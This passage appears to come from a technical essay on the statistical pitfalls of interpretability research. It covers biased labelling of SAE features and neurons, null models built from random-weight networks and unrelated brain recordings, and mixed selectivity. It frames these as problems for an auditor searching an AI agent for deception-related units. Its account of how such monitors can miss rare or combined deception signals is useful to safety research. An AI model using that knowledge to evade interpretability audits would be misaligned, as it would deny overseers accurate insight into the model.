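Templeton and colleagues defend focusing on the strongest activations by arguing that these have the greatest impact on a model's behaviour. They had a second model rate how well about 1,000 activations for each of their four showcase features fitted the feature's label. Strong activations fitted well, but the fit got worse as activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Possible reasons they give include that a weak activation reflects low confidence, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, or that the label is slightly wrong.

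In BERT, even the strongest responses had no single meaning. Neuron 221 appeared to track song meanings in one dataset and dates in another, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call an "interpretability illusion". They gave annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether a set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neuron sets, 82 per cent of the random-direction sets, and 14 per cent of the random samples.

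This is probably because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region of this space, so a new dataset puts a different cluster of sentences at the far end. Some of the patterns may have been imaginary, since annotators differed widely in how many they reported. But some meanings did carry over between datasets. In all four datasets, for about 1.6 per cent of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as activation rose, which would almost never happen by chance.

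Bolukbasi and colleagues had picked their 25 neurons at random, so the illusion didn't come from selecting interpretable neurons. Selecting the inputs was enough.

Automated labelling has the same weakness. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, and then used the label to predict the neuron's activations. Each label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI says only that these labels account for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same set of labels, requiring a neuron to respond to all the text its label describes and to no other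 text. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and interventions on the neurons produced little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels implied.

The high scores came partly from the choice of test passages. Researchers commonly score a label on a mixture of the unit's top examples and random text. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it fits every top example. Exposing the mistake requires passages in which "stop" appears without either word before it. If one passage in 1,000 contains such a "stop", a random sample of 25 will include one only about 2.5 per cent of the time.

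*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* measured how much this matters by adding random inputs to correct labels until they were twice as broad, which should lower a sound score. Plain correlation over a representative set of inputs fell for 99.9 per cent of units, but correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs fell for only 60 per cent. The share of top examples that fit the label, which is essentially the precision score from AlexNet, never fell. Of the 18 measures in the study, five passed both this test and the opposite one, which made labels too narrow. The failures mostly came from rare concepts, the same base-rate problem as with the butterflies.

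Labels on SAE features are more reliable in one respect, because most features with high interpretability scores also respond to new text that resembles their activating examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. People rated 79 per cent of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its genuine examples, so bad imitations don't explain most of the failures.

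Only about 6 per cent of well-scored features failed in this way, which supports researchers who trust such labels. But the sample was favourable, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly 80 per cent of the features they drew. Those features were either too rare to supply enough examples or didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. The new passages also stayed close to the old ones, so a feature labelled "harmful requests" could pass this test and still miss a kind of harmful request absent from its examples. They also found that average sensitivity declines as SAEs get larger.

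### Drawing units at random

Some teams rate a random sample of units instead of selecting interpretable ones. Templeton and colleagues did this when they compared 100 features with 100 neurons. In a manual check of 50 of each, they found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also rated how well the passages that activated each unit matched its label, and the features again did significantly better. The features were not simply copies of individual neurons, because for 82 per cent of a random subset, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

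This is good evidence that a typical feature is easier to interpret than a typical neuron. It is weaker evidence about how interpretable either one is, because the passages were not a fair sample, even though the units were. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists the score for predicted activations among those that mix top-activating and random text. If the resulting bias affects features and neurons alike, it may not change which of them scores higher, but it makes the scores themselves hard to trust.

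Random samples can also show how unusual the most interpretable units are. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) used a task in which people see images that activate a unit strongly or weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it more. They automated the task with a model of image similarity, whose scores correlated with people's at 0.80, and used it to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two vision networks. The automated scores averaged 0.99 for the easiest units and about 0.6 for the hardest, where guessing gives 0.5. The 236 people who then did the task found the easiest units significantly easier than random ones, and random ones significantly easier than the hardest. A report on only the easiest 42 would exaggerate how well people can understand the network. Even the random sample overstates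 this, because both new images come from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues also scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, so a result from one network may not be typical of others.

Estimates of how interpretable a model's features are depend on which features are sampled. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65 per cent of features never became active over ten million tokens, so including these "dead" features in a sample will change the estimate. How often the sampled features are active can matter just as much. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features from a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. It drew equal numbers of features from three frequency bands and tested whether a judge could spot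 one false example among four genuine ones. Of 141 features, 61 beat chance at the 5 per cent level, compared with about seven expected by luck. An earlier attempt sampled a band of more frequently active features and found that almost none were clearly interpretable.

A less encouraging result comes from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026), which tested 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and image dataset. A language model labelled each feature from captions of its top images, then used the label to predict activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Across the 27 combinations, this score did not correlate strongly with any standard measure of SAE quality, including one that rates how similar a feature's images are to each other. As in AlexNet, what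 looks most interpretable depends on the measure, although here the measures rank whole SAEs rather than single units.

This does not show that typical vision features are uninterpretable, because Chiaburu and colleagues selected the 200 features with the highest average activation in each SAE. If those features are active on a large share of images, and if the pattern in the protein model also holds for vision, the typical feature may be clearer than these scores suggest. The researchers also acknowledge that the captions discard visual detail, and their check against human judgement involved 16 people and two features.

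A properly drawn random sample can show how common interpretable units are, at least for one measure and one pool of units. If 70 of 100 random features are interpretable, the share in the whole pool is probably between 61 and 79 per cent, whether the pool holds ten thousand features or 34 million. The sample can't show that a kind of feature is absent, because a kind that makes up one in 10,000 will be missing from 99 per cent of such samples. It also doesn't show how the network uses its features. The 30 uninterpretable features might drive most of the behaviour, and even a clear label doesn't reveal what the network does with a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the text that activates it would look the same either way.

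## Selective units in untrained networks and unrelated recordings

Even when a unit has a clear label and has passed every correction for chance, units just like it may appear in an untrained network. Researchers can test for this with a null model, which is a system or dataset that cannot have the property they are looking for. They run their full method on it and measure how often the method finds the property anyway. If a method finds "value neurons" as often in a network with random weights as in a trained one, then finding them in the trained network is no evidence that training produced them.

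The value of a count of selective units depends on two error rates. Suppose that a share π of the units are genuine, and that the method detects a share s of the genuine units and a share f of all the others. Then

observed share = πs + (1 − π)f

π = (observed share − f)/(s − f)

Suppose a method selects 30 per cent of units and is known to detect 60 per cent of genuine ones (s = 0.6). If its false-positive rate f is 10 per cent, the share of units that are genuine, π, is 40 per cent. If f is 30 per cent, no units are genuine. If s and f are equal, the method selects the same share of units whatever π is, so the count can't be used to estimate π. A null model provides an estimate of f.

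### Place cells in image-recognition networks

Neuroscientists have found neurons in rats that are active in one part of an enclosure (*place cells*), near its walls (*border cells*) or when the animal faces a certain way (*head-direction cells*). A common view is that these cells form the brain's internal map. Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for units that respond in the same ways in networks that had not been trained to navigate. They built a virtual laboratory and took pictures from 289 locations on a 17-by-17 grid, with 24 views at each location, 15 degrees apart. They showed the pictures to two versions each of three image-recognition networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer), one trained to recognise objects and one with its random starting weights.

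They then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A place field, for example, had to cover at least 10 pixels of the activity map and at most half of the enclosure. Many units at every depth of the trained networks met the criteria, and so did units in the untrained networks. Most units responded to a mixture of variables, often location and direction together.

Linear decoders trained on the units' activity predicted location, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than guessing, even for locations and views not used in training. This was true of every network, including the untrained ones. Removing the units with the strongest place, border or direction tuning and retraining the decoder on the rest reduced accuracy only slightly, about as much as removing the same number of units at random. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights reduced accuracy more,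 but decoding still worked after a large share of them were removed. The strength of a unit's tuning was therefore a poor guide to its importance for decoding.

An untrained network is a null model for only some claims about place cells. What the camera sees depends on its location, so the activity of almost any network that processes the pictures will too. The claim that some unit tracks location is therefore true even of a network with random weights. Such a network cannot have acquired the unit by learning to navigate, so finding a similar unit in another system is weak evidence that the unit exists for navigation.

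The journal eLife published the paper with three reviews. The most critical reviewer doubted that the units resembled real spatial cells. Most head-direction cells in the brain depend very little on location, and their preferred directions all rotate together when a prominent landmark moves, even those that face away from it. The networks' direction units varied considerably with location, which suggests that they were responding to particular things in the room. Few units were place cells that did not also depend on direction, and the published examples had weaker tuning than cells in the brain. Another reviewer noted that spatial cells persist in the dark, where a network driven by pictures would have no visual information.

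The critical reviewer also objected to the conclusions about function. The reviewer found it unsurprising that a decoder can read location from many weakly tuned units, and noted that decoding is not navigation. A proper test would make the network navigate and then silence its tuned units. The reviewer added that the case for place cells also rests on experiments that manipulate them in living animals, which the paper ignored. Finally, the reviewer said that researchers must show that the real data do no better than a null model, not just that such a model exists.

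In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said that their networks were null models, not models of the brain, and so did not need to reproduce every finding. They argued that anyone who announces a new cell type should first rule out such alternatives. This is a good defence of the method, but it is more modest than the paper's claim that the search for cell types should be "relegated to history". The evidence supports the modest position. Passing these criteria does not establish what a unit is for, but the paper did not measure whether cells in the brain exceed the null.

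Grid cells are active at regularly spaced points that form a hexagonal pattern. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like units in vision networks, but they had trained those networks to report location in a code modelled on place cells. In a navigation network, hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and strict limits on the size of each training update. In networks that placed images on an abstract plane, a task unrelated to physical space, the units responded at scattered spots without a hexagonal pattern. Grid cells may therefore be less likely than place cells to arise by accident.

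### Action-value neurons where there were none

Many neuroscientists believe that neurons in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represent *action values*, the rewards an animal expects from each action open to it. This is a claim about how an agent makes choices, so it is closer to the concerns of safety research than place cells are. (A later section covers "value neurons" in language models.)

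In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. Researchers estimate the value Q of each action from the animal's history. After each choice, the value of the chosen action changes by

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

where R is 1 if the animal got a reward and 0 if it did not, and α is a learning rate fitted to the animal's behaviour. The researchers then test whether a neuron's activity is related to the two values. If the relation is significant for exactly one of them, they call the unit an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies classified between 10 and 40 per cent of striatal neurons this way.

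Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, ran this analysis on neurons that could not have represented the action values they were tested against. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and paired each one with the action values from an unrelated simulated session. The analysis classified 42 per cent as action-value neurons, when chance would give just under 10 per cent. They then paired real recordings with simulated sessions in the same way. The analysis classified 36 per cent of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex as action-value neurons, and 23 per cent of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The share was 43 per cent for neurons from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum.

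These false positives arise from autocorrelation, since action values and many neurons' firing rates both change slowly. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks (stretches of trials with fixed chances of reward), the false positives did not decrease, and for randomly drifting neurons they should in theory increase with the number of trials. Researchers in two earlier studies had noticed the problem and tried to correct for it, one group by shuffling activity within blocks and the other by adding activity from previous trials to the regression. Both corrections still produced false positives in drifting neurons and unrelated recordings.

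The researchers also simulated neurons that did represent action values, which makes it possible to estimate s as well as f. The table compares four tests on the two kinds of simulated neuron. Chance is about 10 per cent in the first three rows and about 0.25 per cent in the last.

| Test | Genuine action-value neurons detected | Drifting neurons wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 42% | 42% |
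| Comparison with other sessions | 29% | about 10% |
| Trials in random order | 59% | 8.5% |
| Trials in random order, sum and difference of values | 32% | 0.2% |

In the first row s equals f, so counting the neurons that pass the standard test cannot show whether a brain region is full of action-value neurons or has none. The exact match depends on how fast the simulated neurons drift, but real recordings from unrelated experiments gave broadly similar false-positive rates.

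The second test is a permutation test that pairs each neuron's activity with the values from other sessions. The third needs a new experiment, in which the reward probabilities vary randomly from trial to trial and the animal sees a colour that indicates the current ones. The researcher then compares activity late in the session with the true reward probabilities, which have no autocorrelation.

In the fourth test, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent that learns which action to prefer without computing the value of either. Its neurons tracked its *policy*, here the probability that it would choose the first action. The standard analysis classified 38 per cent of them as action-value neurons. Policy is related to the difference between the two action values, so a policy neuron is related to both, but its activity is noisy and often only one of the relations reaches significance.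 The analysis then wrongly treats the other relation as absent and classifies the neuron as representing a single action's value.

Their solution uses the fact that the sum of two values is uncorrelated with their difference if the two values vary by the same amount. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, while a neuron that represents one action's value should follow both the sum and the difference. Requiring neurons to follow both reduced the share of policy neurons that passed to 5 per cent. Anyone trying to infer an agent's goals from its units faces the same ambiguity, because a unit that correlates with an option's value may reflect only the agent's tendency to choose that option.

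When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the permutation test to the actual sessions of 214 neurons from the rat basal ganglia, the share of apparent action-value neurons dropped from 32 per cent to 3.6 per cent. About 2 per cent would pass by chance if each value was tested at their threshold of p < 0.01. The test misses some genuine action-value neurons, but in the simulations it found only about a third fewer than the standard regression, which would not easily explain a ninefold drop. They concluded that the existence of action-value neurons in the striatum was still an open question.

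### What survived stricter tests

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalysing their earlier recordings from 27 rats choosing between the two arms of a maze. As a null model, they first simulated neurons whose trial-to-trial autocorrelation matched that of the real ones. The standard test classified a little over 10 per cent of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance under their criterion. Adding activity from the previous three trials to the regression reduced the share to chance level.

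This is a much smaller problem than Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found, probably in large part because the null models differ. Shin and colleagues simulated neurons that matched the real ones in the correlation between neighbouring trials. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argue that the relevant changes are those over tens of trials, because animals learn on that timescale, and real neurons may drift more over that span than the simulated ones did.

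But the reply does not depend on that null alone. Shin and colleagues used four stricter tests, and all four gave false positives at about the chance rate on the simulated neurons. One was the comparison with other sessions. Another, the pseudosession method, compared each neuron with newly simulated sessions. The other two split each neuron's activity into waves of different frequencies and shifted each wave by a random amount to create artificial activity, which keeps the autocorrelation but removes any link to the task.

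Shin and colleagues applied the tests to 2,613 neurons from eight areas of the rat brain. The pseudosession test and the two wave-based tests found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including the striatum and the hippocampus. They argue that this test was too strict for their experiment. The better arm switched at the start of each block, and blocks were always about 40 trials long, so the values in one session tended to resemble those in another or their inverse. A real action-value neuron would then also be related to the values from "unrelated" sessions, and the test could fail to detect it.

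Whether these neurons represent action values or only policy is harder to settle. Across brain areas, between 26 and 63 per cent of the neurons related to an action value were also related to the sum of the two values, and between 13 and 43 per cent to their difference. At most 23 per cent in any area were related to an action value alone. Recordings from three monkeys, in a task that randomised the values from trial to trial, gave a similar mixture. In all the rat areas the sum had a stronger influence than the difference, which counts against the idea that these neurons represent only policy. But a neuron related to the sum may represent how good the whole situation is rather than what each action is worth.

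So autocorrelation does not account for all the value signals in these recordings, but the evidence that individual neurons represent individual action values remains weaker. Given this difficulty, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had suggested that researchers might learn more from the whole distribution of neurons than from whether each one is significant. Shin and colleagues did this kind of analysis when they compared sum and difference signals across each area.

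### Language models with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the brain scan of a dead salmon, which showed apparent activity until the results were corrected for multiple comparisons, and argues that interpretability research is open to similar false findings. Its simplest example uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several components of the model's activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations too. But a probe trained on the model's layers also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, and the correction will not remove that result. Random layers preserve much of the information in their input, so a probe can still detect words of praise or complaint.

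A fairer comparison is between the trained network and many random ones. The researcher computes a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and the same score for B networks with random weights. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T)/(B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies this test with 100 random networks to three kinds of published result. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The third result was a claim that language models represent geography, based on probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The random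 versions of the model, Pythia-160m, kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Those vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end, while trained layers increased it slightly and were well above the random ones by the final layers. This supports a weaker claim, that the trained layers add to geographical information already in the embeddings.

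Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a second language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features, then used the labels to judge which tokens in a text activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so even the identity of words was lost.

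The features differed, though. In the random models, a feature usually responded to one token or a handful, and this did not change with depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represented more abstract things. A feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" is easy to label, so it gets as high an interpretability score as a feature for a subtle idea. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They also mention contrary results. In earlier work, scores did separate trained from random models with only one layer, and Heap and colleagues' own smallest models showed a larger gap. Another study found that SAEs recovered much more structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

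*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared SAE features from randomised language models with those from the originals and found little similarity, even between corresponding layers. Separate SAEs trained on the same original model, Pythia-70m, resembled each other more. So training changes the features even where it doesn't change their interpretability scores. However, Pythia-70m is also the smallest model in Heap and colleagues' study, and its scores did differ between the trained and randomised versions.

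Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different null model. They kept the trained language model and restricted what the SAE could learn. One version froze the SAE's directions at their random starting values, another froze the part that decides when each feature is active, and a third let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. The third version scored close to ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on how cleanly researchers could edit facts by changing features (0.73 against 0.72). A clean edit might, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

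These two figures are less damaging than they look, because the third version is not very random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting position, so it could turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a useful one can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The fully random versions did worse. With random directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs at the same settings. When the part that decides which features are active was random, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

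In the test most relevant to selection, researchers pick the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measure its accuracy. The best feature in an ordinary SAE reached 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. The best feature did equally well with random directions and reached 0.65 with random activity patterns. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and with that many, some random features will match almost any common distinction by chance. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this, because a random direction that separates two kinds of text will usually separate new examples of them too. The auditor's ten deception units could therefore track deception reliably on new transcripts without being features that the SAE learned or that the agent uses.

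Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, yet explained 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent of the features. If SAEs trained on real networks behave similarly, they are most likely to miss rare features, and deception may well be rare in an auditor's data.

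### Choosing a null model for an audit

Null models differ in what they remove, so an auditor has to choose one that matches the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several. Randomising all the weights removes everything the agent learned. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings shows what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Shuffling the labels tests whether the activity is related to deception at all. Randomly rotating a layer's activity scrambles the individual units but preserves everything a linear probe can read, so it tests whether the units matter or whether any set of directions would work as well. Bolukbasi and colleagues in effect used this null when they compared BERT's neurons with random directions. Rotations and shuffled labels require no retraining, so they are practical even for very large models.

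More than one explanation can exceed the null. The paper illustrates this with a network in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Silencing either unit leaves the output unchanged, so A alone appears to explain the behaviour, and so does B alone. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does not help. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which would not happen if B alone determined the output. The same experiment on B rules out A alone. In a large network, researchers often do not know which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

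A finding that fails to exceed the null is not necessarily spurious. Suppose the auditor's best deception unit scores no higher than the best unit in a copy of the agent with random weights. Both units may still track deception, perhaps because deceptive transcripts contain certain words, and either might help the auditor decide which transcripts to read. The auditor just couldn't conclude from this result that the unit reflects something the agent learned about deception. A more sensitive test might support that conclusion. For example, a test using trials in random order detected 59 per cent of genuine action-value neurons, while the comparison between sessions detected 29 per cent.

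## Brain recordings: mixed selectivity and population codes

Some selective units are hard to explain as artefacts. The best-known are *concept cells*, neurons in the human medial temporal lobe (a region important for memory) that respond to one person or thing in very different pictures. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded them in eight people with epilepsy (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005). Doctors had implanted electrodes in these patients to locate the source of their seizures, so medical need determined where the electrodes went.

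### Cells that respond to one celebrity

Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, including some the researchers picked after interviewing the patient. They noted which pictures made at least one unit respond, meaning that its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level. In a second session soon after, the researchers showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures.

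The researchers recorded 993 units. About a third were single neurons, and the rest were combined signals from several neurons that the electrode could not separate. Only 132 units responded to any picture, and on average these responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures. One neuron responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and at most weakly to the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the written words "Halle Berry", which share no simple visual feature.

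For each responsive unit, the researchers measured how well its activity separated the pictures of one person or thing from all the others, then compared the result with 99 random groups of pictures. In 51 units, the activity separated the real group better than all 99 random groups. Chance alone would produce one or two such units, or about 17 if each unit had a separate chance of passing for each of the 14 or so people and things in a session. This is good evidence that some units respond selectively to one person or thing, because the test used new recordings, not the ones used to choose the pictures. The result doesn't show how a typical neuron behaves, because the 51 units are about 5 per cent of the total and the second session used pictures that had already triggered a response in at least one unit.

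Quian Quiroga and colleagues reasoned that if half an hour and fewer than 100 pictures were enough to find something that activates a cell, the cell probably responds to other things too. They did not claim that the brain has one neuron per celebrity. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

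### How many other things activate a concept cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated the number. Let a be the share of all familiar things that a neuron responds to. If the neuron responds to s of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, then the probability of each value is proportional to

aˢ(1 − a)^(S − s)

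and the average of this distribution is (s + 1)/(S + 2). For a neuron that responded to one picture in 100, the best estimate is therefore that it responds to about 2 per cent of everything the patient knows. One neuron gives only a rough estimate, so the researchers extended the method to whole sessions and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 of them. The average came to 0.54 per cent. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to some 50 to 150 of them, and each thing activates about five million neurons.

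The estimate of 0.54 per cent could be too low or too high. It comes from a model that treats all neurons as equally selective and predicts that about 16 of the 42 units in a typical session will respond to something, but only about 8 did. Many of the unresponsive units may have some other function, in which case the remaining units respond to more things than the estimate suggests. Leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised the estimate to 0.9 per cent. The estimate could also be too high, because electrodes miss neurons that never fire and familiar faces may evoke more responses than other pictures. Waydo and colleagues therefore regard their figure as an upper bound.

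A neuron that responds to 100 things will usually seem to respond to only one, if it responds at all during testing. Suppose it responds to 0.5 per cent of 20,000 familiar things, and the patient sees pictures of 94 of them, chosen at random. The chance that it responds to none is 62 per cent, and to exactly one, 29 per cent. Of the neurons like this that respond at all, nearly four in five will respond to a single picture. For the same reason, an auditor who tests units against a few dozen concepts will overestimate how selective the units are.

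Researchers who study concept cells think these cells work together. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, describes each concept as the joint firing of an assembly of cells. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units while 25 patients viewed 100 images from ten categories. Classifiers trained on the units' joint activity could identify the category of images left out of training.

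The more recent *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports that each of these cells responds to whatever falls within one region of a space of visual features. This would make its responses rare even if it stored no idea of a person. The explanation fits responses to pictures better than responses to a written name.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

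Outside the medial temporal lobe, neurons are often much harder to label. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) note that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. If each neuron served only one task, two or three tasks would use up the region's neurons. Many of these neurons instead have mixed selectivity, and their responses to combinations of variables can't be predicted from their responses to each variable alone.

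A small example shows why such a unit matters and how a ranking can miss it. Let a be whether an agent believes a statement and b whether it asserts the statement. The agent lies when a and b differ, meaning it asserts what it disbelieves or denies what it believes. Unit A tracks belief, unit B tracks assertion, and unit X is active when the agent lies, because it responds when exactly one of a and b is true, a condition known as *exclusive or*.

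| Believes it (a) | Asserts it (b) | Unit A | Unit B | Unit X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, X's average activity is 0.5 whether or not the agent believes the statement and whether or not it asserts it, so its selectivity for both belief and assertion is zero. Anyone who ranks units by either selectivity will put X at the bottom and discard it.

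But a linear readout can't detect lies without X or something like it. It multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Let the weights be u for A and v for B. The readout must not raise an alarm in the first row, so t must be at least 0. It must raise one in the second and third rows, so v and u must each exceed t. Their sum then exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the readout also raises an alarm in the last row, where the agent is honest. With X available, a weight of 1 on X and 0 on the others is enough.

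X is an extreme case. A unit that is active only when a and b are both true would also solve the problem, because X = A + B − 2 × (both). Its average activity differs by 0.5 between the values of each variable, compared with 1 for a pure unit, so it would still appear in a ranking, but lower down. A unit that only adds a and b would not help. An auditor who ranked units by lying itself would find X immediately, so the risk comes from combinations that nobody thought to test. Twenty yes-or-no variables form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

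Fusi and colleagues describe the benefit of mixing in terms of *dimensionality*. Each condition in a task is a point whose coordinates are the activities of all the neurons, and the dimensionality is the number of axes needed to locate all the points. With A and B alone, the four conditions lie in a plane, and a linear readout can divide them into two groups in 14 of the 16 possible ways. Adding X turns the four points into the corners of a tetrahedron, and a linear readout can then make all 16 divisions. In general, n variables with k values each have kⁿ combinations, but neurons that each track one variable can supply at most n(k − 1) + 1 dimensions, counting one for the distance of the points from the origin. Three variables with four values each have 64 combinations, for which such neurons supply at most 10 dimensions.

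The main experimental support is a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, which Fusi and colleagues review. Monkeys saw two pictures one after the other and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it from memory. The researchers used recordings from the prefrontal cortex to estimate dimensionality, counting how many two-way divisions of the task's conditions a linear readout could make. They tested each readout on held-out trials.

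The dimensionality reached the maximum that the task allowed. It collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, even though a readout could still identify both pictures. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the pictures, since the loss was in the part of the activity that represented combinations. In another analysis, the researchers added noise to the data until no neuron's average response distinguished the values of a given variable. Ranking neurons by selectivity would then have found nothing, but the researchers could still decode the variable from the whole population.

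*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the recordings reached the maximum only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling it, though a simulated population of pure neurons with the same noise fell short even then. The link between the collapse and mistakes is a correlation, so something else, such as a lapse in attention, might have caused both.

Mixing also has drawbacks. Fusi and colleagues say that when a task depends on a single variable, the best representation contains only that variable, because a readout then generalises better from few examples. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports recordings that fit this, from an experiment in which only the context mattered for the task. As the animals learned, an irrelevant variable and its exclusive-or with the context became harder to decode, while the context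 remained as easy to decode as before. Dimensionality also fell. The purity of a neuron therefore depends partly on the task and how well the animal has learned it.

Other work suggests that mixing has uses besides flexible readout. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that nonlinear mixing protects information against noise, even when no task requires combinations of variables. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* links a simpler kind of mixing, in which a neuron adds variables together, with the ability to generalise from one social situation to another.

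### Adding up weak units

Ranking units can lose information even when none has mixed selectivity, because it drops units that are individually weak. A unit's *discriminability* d is the difference between its average responses to two classes of input, divided by the standard deviation of its responses within a class. Suppose an auditor must tell an honest transcript from a deceptive one. If responses follow a bell curve, choosing the transcript with the stronger response succeeds with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d = 0.2, the auditor is right about 56 per cent of the time.

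Now suppose that the auditor adds up 400 such units, and that their noise is independent. The difference between the classes becomes 400 times as large, but the standard deviation becomes only √400 = 20 times as large. For N units,

total discriminability = d√N = 0.2 × 20 = 4

and the auditor is right 99.8 per cent of the time. Any ten of the units would give about 67 per cent.

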